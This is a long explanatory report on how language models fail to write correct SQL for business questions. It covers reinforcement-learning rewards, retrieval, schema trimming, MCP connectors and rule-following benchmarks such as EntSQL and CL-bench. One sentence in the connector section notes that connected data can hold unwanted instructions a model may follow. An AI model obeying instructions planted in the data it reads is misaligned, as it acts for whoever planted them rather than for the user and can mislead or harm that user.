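This is a reason not to train a model on the retailer's stock manual and expect correct queries. The model might learn to repeat that `units` is an end-of-day count but still write queries that add it across days. Training on finished queries would teach the model to write correct ones more directly, though someone would have to write or check the examples. Context distillation could train a document's effects into the weights, but the Anthropic researchers who introduced it tested it on general helpfulness rather than database definitions.

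Training may be better suited to skills than to facts. In Liu, Wan and Liu's experiment, for example, a small model learned through training to find the rule behind a set of examples. A model could also be trained to inspect tables and apply definitions, while the definitions stay in its prompt.

### Rewarding queries that return the right result

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try a task repeatedly and rewarding its successes. According to Dave and colleagues, many of the strongest text-to-SQL systems on public leaderboards now rely on it. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) uses a typical scoring rule, in which a query gets 1 if its result matches that of the reference query and 0 otherwise.

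In a common version, the model writes several queries for the same question, and training compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four queries for the manager's question, and one returns the correct answer, 120, while the others return 410. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct query has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58. Training then makes the correct query more likely and the others less likely.

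If all four queries return 410, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore strengthen a good habit only if the model already shows it occasionally. A model that has never read about the staff-goods rule is extremely unlikely to leave out code 7 on Fridays by chance.

Zhu and Choi found that the reference queries were a major weakness of earlier attempts. SQL experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set, with two to four rounds of correction on each. They found errors in 61% of the examples and corrected the reference query in 52%. A language model had checked the examples first but found only 24.5% of the errors, so the work couldn't be left to software.

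They then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, and tested it on 498 BIRD questions in two corrected versions. One version corrects only the reference queries, while the other also corrects the questions and hints:

| Training | Queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD's original examples | 7.0 points lower | 5.0 points lower |
| The corrected examples | 7.2 points higher | 5.0 points higher |
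| The corrected examples, with improved rewards | 10.0 points higher | 8.8 points higher |

The changes are relative to the model before this training. Training on the original examples made the model worse, although there were almost four times as many of them. The best version scored 91.4% and 93.8%. Taking the most common result of 16 attempts raised these scores to 93.0% and 94.2%. This matches the human score of 92.96%, though people were tested on other BIRD questions. OpenSearch-SQL, the best system that Zhu and Choi tested with a fixed model (GPT-5.2), scored 82.9% and 88.2%.

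The improved rewards address two problems with rewarding only correct results. First, a wrong query can return the right result by accident, just as it can pass a test of execution accuracy. Zhu and Choi used a program that looks for data on which two queries would give different results, and found that 32.8% of the rewarded queries weren't equivalent to the reference query. Such queries now get a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. The reduction is small because the program can't handle every query reliably.

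The trained model also sometimes failed to follow the hints supplied with the questions. One hint defined "sodium-free" as `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. Such mistakes caused 8 of 33 failures in a pilot study. Zhu and Choi then required the model to restate each hint as a condition and check its query against that condition, and penalized it for skipping either step. Afterwards, only 1 of 23 failures had this cause.

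BIRD's test databases don't appear in its training set, so the model can't have learned their meanings during training. It learned to write better SQL and to use the schema and hints in its prompt. Zhu and Choi's result is therefore strong evidence for training a model to use definitions, but it provides little evidence about whether to train a company's definitions into the weights.

The skill also transferred only partly to harder databases. Zhu and Choi trained another open model, Qwen3-235B, on the same corrected examples but without the improved rewards. It scored 37.04% on 135 problems from Spider 2.0. On Spider 2.0-Snow it reached 55.58% with 128 attempts per question, well below the top leaderboard score of 90.31.

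### What training costs a company

Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) note in *DexterSQL* that fine-tuning needs a lot of labelled data and that a company has to repeat it for every new model or subject area. But a trained model can be cheaper to run. Zhu and Choi's best model cost 37% less per query than OpenSearch-SQL because it didn't need a long series of additional steps.

How quickly training goes out of date depends on what it taught. The habit of checking for missing values remains useful when a schema changes. But if a retailer has trained a model to treat `units` as a daily count and then starts recording sales in that column, the model will keep using the old meaning. The retailer would have to retrain it or override the old meaning with an instruction, which the model may not follow.

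Mistakes in the weights are also much harder to find than mistakes in a document. Many of BIRD's original queries counted the same person several times because they lacked the SQL keyword `DISTINCT`. A model trained on them used it correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Zhu and Choi found this by testing the model and comparing its errors with those in the training data.

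## Whether finding the right material is enough

The team behind OpenAI's data agent considers finding the right table its biggest problem. If most queries are wrong because the prompt lacked a table, column or definition the model needed, a company should improve its search before it buys a semantic layer or trains a model. Researchers can test whether missing material is the main cause by giving a model exactly the tables it needs and counting the queries that are still wrong.

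### How retrieval works

A stock manual with hundreds of pages may not fit into a prompt, and sending all of it with every question would be expensive. Retrieval software therefore picks out a few passages:

1. It splits the manual into passages, each perhaps a paragraph long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector of several hundred numbers. Its training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
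3. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
4. The software inserts the top few passages into the prompt.

A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is

similarity = (q · p) / (length of q × length of p)

where q · p means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

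Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and that the question "How many units are in stock?" became (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors below have a length of 1, so the similarity is just q · p:

| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Stores count the units on their shelves at closing time." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "The deliveries table lists the units received from suppliers." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
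| "Never add these counts across days." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |

If the software inserts two passages, the model receives text about deliveries but not the rule that would prevent the 410 error. Splitting the text caused part of the problem, because on its own the rule mentions neither units nor stock, and "these counts" no longer refers to anything. Longer passages would have kept the rule with the sentence before it, and inserting three passages would have included the rule, but either change also adds more irrelevant text.

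Similar wording can matter as much as similar meaning, especially for technical names such as `x7`. In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) therefore combine cosine similarity with BM25, which scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They put the two scores on the same scale for each question and add them.

### How schema selection works

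A large company's schema can also be too long for a prompt. In schema selection, software chooses the tables and columns that the model will see when it writes the query. Some systems search descriptions of tables in the same way as passages from a manual. Others ask a model to list the relevant columns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, start from a draft query instead:

1. The model reads the whole schema and writes a draft.
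2. A program lists the columns that the draft uses.
3. It adds columns with similar meanings or the same data, in case the draft used the wrong one.
4. The model writes a new query from the question, the draft and this shorter schema.

The method depends on the draft. If the draft for the manager's question is `SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock`, the list contains only `units`. The program might then add the similar-looking `deliveries.units` but leave out `day`, which the correct query needs.

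Small misses like this add up. If a query needs eight columns and the software has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all eight only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). To find all eight 95% of the time, it would need a 99.4% chance of finding each one. Real misses are not independent, because a method that overlooks a table loses all its columns at once, but the gap between the rate of finding each column and the rate of finding all of them is still large in practice.

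Luoma and Kumar (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Schema Subsetting*, measured it for seven published methods and one of their own. They counted a table or column as needed if the reference query used it. These are some of the results for databases with fewer than 100 columns:

| Method | Average share of needed names found | Questions for which it found every needed name |
|---|---|---|
| RSL-SQL | 95% | 86% |
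| Crush | 91% | 64% |
| DIN-SQL | 86% | 50% |
| CHESS | 75% | 26% |

Luoma and Kumar report that CHESS found every needed name for only 26% of these questions, but the two strongest models answered 44% correctly from its selections. The paper's conclusion that one missing name all but guarantees a wrong query therefore seems too strong. A model can presumably reach the same result through different columns, or guess a missing name from a hint in the prompt.

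### Whether to trim the schema

A shorter schema takes less computation to process and is less likely to confuse the model. Luoma and Kumar tested the second point by removing unneeded names at random from the full schema. Accuracy generally rose as the share of unneeded names fell. In June 2025, 5 of the top 15 entries on BIRD's leaderboard trimmed their schemas.

Maamari and colleagues (2024) argued the opposite in *The Death of Schema Linking?*. They tested four selection methods on BIRD and concluded that models need schema linking less as they become more capable. A strong model can ignore irrelevant columns, but it usually can't use one that is missing from the prompt. In Luoma and Kumar's summary of the argument, the risk of leaving out something necessary can cancel any benefit of a shorter prompt.

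Maamari and colleagues used BIRD, whose databases are fairly small, so their results left open what happens with larger ones. Luoma and Kumar added two other test sets and enlarged BIRD's databases with extra tables written by a language model. The table below shows the percentage of correct queries for their two strongest models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three cheaper ones. "Best method" is the selection method that did best at each size, and "perfect" is a schema with only the names in the reference query:

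| Columns in the database | Strong models: whole schema | Best method | Perfect | Cheaper models: whole schema | Best method | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 58 | 56 | 64 | 51 | 50 | 59 |
| 100 to 999 | 49 | 48 | 53 | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 40 | 39 | 48 | 19 | 29 | 42 |
| 2,500 to 49,999 | 37 | 36 | 45 | 26 | 33 | 41 |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 38 | 31 | 66 | 4 | 27 | 62 |

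The questions differ from row to row, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The strong models did best with the whole schema at every size, as Maamari and colleagues would expect. For the cheaper models, trimming made little difference below 1,000 columns but helped a lot above that. The trimming results are somewhat better than a company could expect in practice, because it wouldn't know in advance which method would do best on its database.

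There are fewer natural examples at the larger sizes, where most of the questions come from the enlarged BIRD databases. The models may have seen BIRD's original questions in training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also well behind current models. If newer models are even better at ignoring irrelevant columns, companies that use them will trim schemas mainly to save money. Luoma and Kumar's method, SKALPEL, used 46 to 90% fewer tokens than the whole schema, depending on the schema's size, with similar accuracy in most of their comparisons.

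The MCI-SQL results seem to contradict this, but they don't isolate the effect of trimming the schema. When Wang and colleagues added schema selection to GPT-4o on BIRD, whose databases are small, accuracy rose from 58.67% to 66.56%. The added step also gave the model example values relevant to the question, which may account for some of the gain.

Another of their tests supports selecting columns generously. When the method left out the additional similar columns, the share of selected columns that the query needed rose from 84% to 96%. But the method also missed slightly more of the needed columns, and accuracy fell a little, from 67.5% to 66.0%.

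### Long prompts

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that models became less reliable as their input grew longer, even when the tasks stayed equally difficult. Their technical report, *Context Rot*, was published by Chroma, which makes software for vector search. A company that skips the search and puts everything in the prompt may therefore get less reliable answers. Luoma and Kumar point out that some recent models are good at finding one planted fact in a long text. Deciding which of thousands of columns a question needs is harder, because many of them look plausible.

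The database tests show a similar pattern but can't fully separate length from distraction, because adding columns increases both. Luoma and Kumar also analysed 183,825 queries statistically and found that larger selections went with lower accuracy, even after they accounted for how many needed names each selection contained and how many unneeded ones. But the three quantities are linked:

names selected = names needed × share of needed names found / share of selected names that were needed

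If two selections are equally complete and precise, the larger one belongs to a question that needs more columns. Such questions are usually harder, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from the difficulty of the questions.

### Looking things up through a connector

With a connector, the model can look up tables as it needs them, so nobody has to choose the material in advance. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connectors, in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every data source. The first ready-made connections included one for Postgres, a popular database (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024).

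The official description of the Model Context Protocol defines three parts. The host is the application where the manager asks the question. It manages the conversation and controls what the model may connect to. The server is a program that provides access to a data source. The client is a part of the host that communicates with one server, so a host connected to three servers has three clients.

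A server can offer data to read, templates for prompts, and tools, which are functions that the model can call. It advertises each tool with a name, usually a description, and the inputs that the tool accepts. The retailer's server might advertise this one:

```
name: run_query
description: Run a read-only SQL query on the retailer's database.
input: query (text, required)
```

Suppose it also has a tool called `describe_table`. The manager's question about stock could then lead to these steps:

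1. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the host adds their descriptions to the model's context.
2. The model writes a call to `describe_table` for the `stock` table, and the client sends it to the server.
3. The server returns the column names and types: `store` (text), `day` (date) and `units` (integer). The host adds them to the context.
4. The model writes a call to `run_query` with `SELECT SUM(units) FROM stock`.
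5. The server runs the query and returns 410. The host adds this result to the context, and the model tells the manager that 410 units are in stock.

Every part of the connection worked, and the model had complete access to current data. But it lacked the information that `units` is an end-of-day count, because the type "integer" fits daily sales equally well.

The Model Context Protocol's error messages don't help here either. Under its rules for tools, a server should report problems such as a wrongly formatted date, so that the model can correct its call and retry. The query for 410 causes no such problem, so the server reports success. The server also can't check whether the query fits the question, because the host keeps the conversation and the server receives only the call.

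The retailer could add the meaning to the server. `describe_table` could return a description along with each type, or a `current_stock` tool could run a query that someone at the company has written and checked. Fabiane Nardon's team chose the second approach at TOTVS, a Brazilian company that makes business software. Nardon explains in *Architecting the Data Layer for AI Agents* that the team's tools are predefined database queries, usually written by people who know the data. As with a semantic layer, the model can get only what someone has prepared.

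Someone still has to choose the definitions. Nardon points out that marketing and finance may mean different things by "active customer". At a previous employer, people spent a week in meetings trying to agree on a definition of "churn" (the loss of customers) and failed. A search could find both departments' definitions of "active customer", but it wouldn't show which one the manager meant.

When a server has many tools, selecting the right ones is again a problem. The descriptions of 100 tools can take up a lot of the context, so TOTVS stores them outside it and lets the model search for the few it needs. A poor search can miss the right tool, just as it can miss the right column. Connected data can also contain unwanted instructions that a model may follow.

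Use of MCP has grown quickly. Since a major revision in July 2026, each request carries everything a server needs to handle it, so any copy of the server can respond, which makes it easier to serve many users. At the time of that release, the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August reached 98 times their January level. That foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project (noze, *MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). By MCP's second anniversary in November, more than 2,500 people had contributed to it (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). These figures show how widely models are connected to data, but not how often they interpret the data correctly.

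### What descriptions add to the right tables

Bouattour and colleagues compared the value of finding the right tables with the value of explaining them. They used data that Intel, the chipmaker, collects from its customers' computers. Their sample had 25 tables, and the 30 test questions came from queries that Intel's experts had written for their own work. GPT-4.1 answered each question with different sets of tables in the prompt, with and without descriptions of the tables and columns from Intel's documentation:

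| Tables in the prompt | Schema only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly those needed | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| The top 10 from a search | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| All 25 | 36.7% | about 63% |

Given only the schema for exactly the right tables, GPT-4.1 still got 17 of the 30 questions wrong. Nine of the 17 queries didn't run, and the other eight returned wrong results. Narrowing the schema from all 25 tables to the right ones added two correct answers, while describing all 25 tables added eight.

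The search could also be too narrow. When it supplied only the top three tables, accuracy with the schema alone fell to 26.7%.

Descriptions helped most in combination with example queries. When the model was given exactly the right tables, descriptions alone raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 17, examples alone raised it to 16, and both together raised it to 25. Adding an automatic check for malformed queries raised it to 27. The test is small, so a difference of one or two questions may be due to chance, but the gain of 12 from descriptions and examples together is probably not.

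This test doesn't fully separate search from descriptions, because Bouattour and colleagues' search software used the descriptions to rank tables even when GPT-4.1 didn't see them. Good documentation can therefore help a company both find a table and use it.

It matters what the descriptions contain. Wang and colleagues started with the information that MCI-SQL normally supplies about each table and column, which gave an accuracy of 67.5% on a small version of BIRD. They then removed or added one kind at a time:

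| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove value patterns and ranges | 62.0% |
| Remove links to similar columns | 66.0% |
| Remove descriptions of tables | 66.5% |
| Remove information on how columns depend on each other | 67.0% |
| Add the number of rows | 66.0% |
| Add the number of missing values | 65.0% |
| Add the minimum length of values | 66.5% |

Most of these changes are small, and some could be chance. The largest drop came from removing value patterns and ranges, which show how the database stores its data. For instance, a pattern can show that a query should search for "0040" rather than "40". In every version, Wang and colleagues kept the descriptions of what each column means, so the table doesn't measure how much those descriptions help.

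Software can compute patterns and ranges from the data, but it can't always work out what the values mean. Wang and colleagues give the example of a column called `money` that contains whole numbers. People familiar with the business know whether the amounts are in US or Canadian currency, and whether they are in dollars or cents.

### Which errors better search removes

A model can give a wrong answer because the prompt lacked necessary information or because the model failed to use it. Joren and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Sufficient Context*, a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved text. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. Stronger models usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Weaker models often failed even with sufficient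 context.

The schema alone does not give the model enough context to answer the stock question. A better search would fix this if the retailer's manual contains the rule about `units`, but not if nobody has written the rule down. If the model reads the rule but still adds up all the days, the search has found the right material and the model has failed to apply it.

Luoma and Kumar's results give a rough idea of how many errors better schema selection could prevent. On databases with fewer than 100 columns, their strong models got 42% of the questions wrong with the whole schema and 36% wrong with a perfect selection, a reduction of about one error in seven. On databases with 100 to 49,999 columns, perfect selection removed 8 to 13% of the errors. It removed nearly half only on the largest databases, where the error rate fell from 62% to 34%.

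These shares are probably too high for any real search, because a perfect selection also shows the model which columns the reference query uses. But they cover only the names of tables and columns, and finding the right definitions in a large collection of documents could remove further errors. Cube's test suggests a rough limit. Its models had the whole document in the prompt and didn't have to search, but the document corrected only about half of their errors.

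The causes of the remaining errors also suggest that finding the right material is not enough. Wang and colleagues examined MCI-SQL's failures on a corrected version of BIRD and found that 27% began with column selection, about the same share that Lei and colleagues attributed to schema linking on Spider 2.0. Another 41% began when the model wrote the query, mainly because it misunderstood the business logic. The rest involved details such as how to handle missing values or which columns to return.

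Semantic errors on small and medium-sized databases are therefore not mainly search failures, at least with strong models. Better search can remove errors caused by a prompt that lacks the right table, the stored form of a value or a rule buried in a long manual. A retailer with 25 tables would probably gain more from describing its columns than from improving search. A company with 50,000 columns needs good descriptions and, unless it uses a very strong model, good search as well.

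## Whether models can apply the rules they are given

Better search helps only if a model applies what it finds. Cube's test doesn't clearly show how often models do this, because its document lacked some definitions the questions needed. Two larger tests from 2026 were designed to include the necessary knowledge in the prompt, so they show more clearly how often a model fails to apply a rule it was given.

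### A company's own questions

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions taken from the logs of people asking about one company's data. The questions cover treasury, finance, human resources, business management, and union and party work. For each question, experts wrote a reference query, a short hint with the key business rules, and a longer document that builds on the hint and other company material. In 96% of cases, the question and schema are not enough to write the query.

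The documents average 3,400 to 6,100 tokens, depending on the subject, so they fit easily into a current model's context. Seven models each wrote a single query per question without running it. The eighth system, Claude Code, is an agent that could test and correct its drafts. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the seven models. The table shows execution accuracy on the English version of the test:

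| System | Schema only | With document | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 5.5% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 5.7% | 12.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

The documents roughly doubled most scores, though the improvement came mainly from the treasury questions. Hints worked better than documents for every system. Running drafts also helped, since Claude Code scored about 4 points higher than Sonnet alone when both had rules. But even with an expert-written hint for each question, the best system got almost four out of five wrong.

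### Selecting rules and combining them

People did much better with the same hints. Liao and colleagues gave experts 212 of the questions and compared their queries with Claude Code's:

| | Schema only | With document | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33.5% (71 right) | 46.2% (98) | 84.0% (178) |
| Claude Code | 6.1% (13 right) | 14.6% (31) | 20.3% (43) |

To write a query, a system has to select the relevant rules and then combine them. With a hint, the rules are already selected. The experts answered 80 more questions correctly when hints replaced the document, so their main difficulty had been finding the rules. Claude Code answered only 12 more correctly, so most of its failures had another cause, probably the step from rules to SQL.

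The comparison somewhat favours the experts. They answered a third of the questions from the schema alone, which suggests that they already knew this kind of data, and Liao and colleagues don't say whether the experts worked at the company. But prior knowledge can't explain why the hints helped the experts so much more than they helped Claude Code. Compared with the schema alone, hints added 107 right answers for the experts, about three-quarters of the questions they had missed, and 30 for Claude Code, or 15% of its misses.

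The `stock` table can show why combining rules is harder than following one. Suppose the manager asks how far today's stock is below the average, and the prompt contains these rules:

- "Today" means the latest day in the table.
- Total stock adds up the stores.
- For average stock, add up the stores for each day, then average the days.

A correct query has to use all three:

```
WITH daily AS (
  SELECT day, SUM(units) AS total
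  FROM stock GROUP BY day)
SELECT AVG(total) - (SELECT total FROM daily
       WHERE day = (SELECT MAX(day) FROM daily))
FROM daily;
```

This returns 16.7, which is 136.7 minus 120. A query that follows the first two rules but uses `AVG(units)` for the average returns 68.3 minus 120, so the manager would read that stock is 51.7 units *above* average. A query that looks up the calendar date returns no rows. EntSQL's reference queries average 389 tokens, several times the length of this one, so there are many more chances to make such a mistake.

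Accuracy fell as the reference queries got longer. With hints, Claude Code correctly answered 33.8% of the questions whose reference query had fewer than 200 tokens, and 10.4% of those whose query had more than 400. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code still got two-thirds of the questions with short queries wrong.

Liao and colleagues also classified 982 of Qwen 3.6 Max's failures by their main error and found mostly semantic errors. A wrong filter, such as a missing condition or an incorrect code, accounted for 54.6% of the failures. Another 14.4% covered the wrong data, such as the wrong reporting period, and 10.0% added up or averaged figures incorrectly.

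### The finance questions

Finance accounts for 351 of the 1,066 questions, and the eight systems got almost none of them right. Their average accuracy was 0.0% with the schema, 0.0% with documents and 0.1% with hints, which is about three correct answers in 2,808 attempts. The original Chinese questions gave much the same result, so the translation doesn't explain the low accuracy.

Liao and colleagues attribute these scores to the many steps and precise business reasoning that finance questions require. However, 16 of the finance questions have short reference queries, and the systems failed on nearly all of those too. Scores this low could mean that the reference answers follow unwritten conventions.

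Execution accuracy depends on the form of a result as well as its figures, apart from details such as row order. In the stock example, a sensible analyst might return 16.7, −16.7 or 12.2%, or might include the two totals in extra columns. If the finance department always reports such comparisons in one form and the prompt doesn't mention it, every system will fail however well it applies the business rules. Reviewers also checked the hints and documents for proprietary business logic before publication, and may have removed some rules that the reference queries could still depend on.

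The experts' results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Claude Code scored about the same on the 212 questions as on the whole test, so finance questions probably made up a similar share of both, or about 70 of the 212. With hints, the experts got only 34 questions wrong. Even if all 34 were finance questions, the experts would have matched the reference answer on at least half of the finance questions, though they may have known the company's habits from experience.

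The error labels also suggest that unstated conventions may explain some of the finance failures, but probably not all. A missing column would probably be labelled "other", which covers 21.1% of Qwen's failures, while finance questions probably make up more than a third of all its failures. Regrading the answers by their figures alone, ignoring extra columns, signs and rounding, would show more clearly how many failures these conventions explain.

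Even without the finance questions, Claude Code's score with hints would rise only to about 32%, still far below the experts' 84%.

### Rules that no model could have learned in training

CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can use new knowledge in subjects other than databases. Experts prepared 500 contexts, such as the laws of an invented country, altered scientific definitions and manuals for very recent products, and wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The prompt includes all the material needed for each task. The best model solved 23.7% of the tasks, while a model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1%.

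Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and an answer that misses one counts as a failure. The chances multiply, as they do when a model must find every column a query needs, so a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only 43% of tasks. Such strict scoring makes sense for a safety procedure, where one missing step can ruin the result, but a person might still find a failed answer useful.

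Mistakes in grading also add up. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and people who reviewed a sample of its judgments found more than 90% of them correct. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that an answer had met, about 15% of perfect answers would fail. Dou and colleagues didn't test people on CL-bench, so we don't know how well a person would do with the same material.

They tested ten models and sorted each model's failures by type. "Ignored" means that the answer left out relevant information from the context, and "misused" means that it applied the information incorrectly. One answer can have several faults:

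| Model | Tasks solved | Failures: ignored context | Failures: misused context | Failures: wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
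| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The better models generally ignored less of the context, but misuse of the context was about equally common in all ten models' failures. The EntSQL result is similar. Hints removed most of the need to search for a rule, but the agent still usually failed to turn the rule into the right query.

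Models did best where the context was laid out like a reference manual. On tasks about legal and regulatory texts laid out this way, every model solved more than 29%, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Models did worst, solving about 12% on average, where they had to infer an underlying law from data or operate in a simulated environment. If a company writes its rules down clearly, the model doesn't have to infer them, which is harder.

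### The drone that never got its clearance

One CL-bench task shows how a model can follow the most obvious rule and miss others. The context documents an invented drone-delivery system with separate functions for navigation, cargo and safety. Under its instructions, the model must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and insists on skipping the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`. A good answer has to do several things:

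1. Refuse to use that function, because the documentation doesn't contain it.
2. Write an alternative delivery plan with documented functions.
3. Include `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires for legal clearance.
4. Fill in the details of this delivery, including D-998 and Sector 4.

Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the invented function and offered an alternative. But its plan left out the clearance and did not specify the drone or the destination, so it met two of the task's four requirements and failed.

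The user had drawn attention to the forbidden function by naming it. The request didn't mention airspace clearance, so the model had to realise that the rule applied. The stock question is hard for the same reason, because a manager who asks how many units are in stock doesn't mention that `units` is a daily count.

### Later scores

Scores on CL-bench have risen slowly. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported on 24 May that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had taken first place with 27.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 entries with 20.8%. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists 20.5% for MiniMax M3.

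Newer models have also struggled on CL-bench Life, a companion test with 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna solved an average of 14.6% of the tasks when they answered directly. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models reply in chess notation.

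The chess example is typical. The four models met a requirement 81% of the time when the final request contained most of its words, and 67% of the time otherwise.

### Listing the rules before answering

Models that overlook rules the request doesn't mention might do better if they are made to look for such rules first. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on CL-bench in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. They began with twelve existing methods that retrieve parts of the context, reorganise it, or have the model check its own answer. GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks when it answered directly at a medium reasoning setting. The twelve methods scored between 19.00% and 23.33%, so the best gained only 0.78 points.

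That comparison may have used fewer tasks than reported. Zhong and colleagues report using all 1,899, but all twelve scores are exact multiples of one-third of a percent, as they would be if each method had run on 300 tasks. With 300 tasks, a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements, and it failed 281 tasks by missing only one. Passing those tasks would have raised its score to about 37%. In 75.3% of these near-misses, the answer broke a local rule, meaning a rule about how to respond that applies only in that context. For example, one context requires a log to contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever an event number is missing. An answer that calls the gap "missing_id" breaks this rule even though it correctly identifies the gap.

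However, local rules weren't especially hard for the model, which met 76.7% of the requirements based on them and 73.4% of those based on facts. Rules account for so many near-misses partly because CL-bench checks so many rules.

Nearly all the local rules (95.5%) could be traced to the prompt, which stated most of them outright, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's request. A search for passages that resemble the request will therefore tend to miss a logging rule elsewhere in the manual, which helps explain why retrieval did so little.

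Zhong and colleagues then had the model work in four steps:

1. It reads the task and context and lists the rules that a valid answer must follow.
2. It writes a draft with this list in the prompt.
3. It checks the draft against each item on the list.
4. It repairs the items that the check marked as broken or only partly met.

The model never sees CL-bench's own requirements for the task. The researchers also tried versions with steps missing or changed:

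| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.55% |
| List the rules, then answer | 26.09% |
| All four steps | 28.14% |
| All four steps, without sample lists from other tasks | 26.67% |
| Check and repair without a list | 24.32% |
| Answer first, then list, check and repair | 23.67% |
| All four steps with one general list for every task | 24.00% |
| All four steps with a list from another task | 22.00% |

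The list alone produced most of the gain, but it had to come before the answer and fit the task. Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, gained similar amounts from the full method (6.2 and 5.3 points). Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because choosing the most common of several answers used about as many tokens and reached only 24.12%. But the four steps generated 91,600 tokens per task, compared with 18,900 for a direct answer, and took about three times as long.

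Part of the gain may come from learning what CL-bench's graders look for. The full method shows the model ten sample lists from other tasks, and the model's solve rate was 1.5 points lower without them.

### Knowing a rule and using it

GPT-5.1 could find most of the rules when asked to list them. Its lists covered, at least in part, 94% of the CL-bench requirements that Zhong and colleagues could clearly classify. When it answered directly, the model often failed to apply rules it could have listed.

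Stating a rule and using it are therefore partly separate abilities. Models in Liu, Wan and Liu's experiment with labelled items had the opposite problem. They applied a pattern fairly well but couldn't state the rule behind it.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Of the requirements that GPT-5.1 still missed after all four steps, 83% were on its list. Zhong and colleagues conclude that carrying out the rules is now the main obstacle. But judging by the paper's pass rates, that 83% consists of about 37% that the list fully covered and about 46% that it only partly covered. The model may have missed the partly covered requirements because the rules it wrote down were too vague to follow correctly.

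Even when the list covered a requirement well, the final answer missed it 11% of the time. An average task has 16.6 requirements, so if the failures were independent, a model with this failure rate would fail about 86% of tasks by missing at least one requirement. Long database queries have the same problem, because one wrong filter can spoil the result even if everything else is right.

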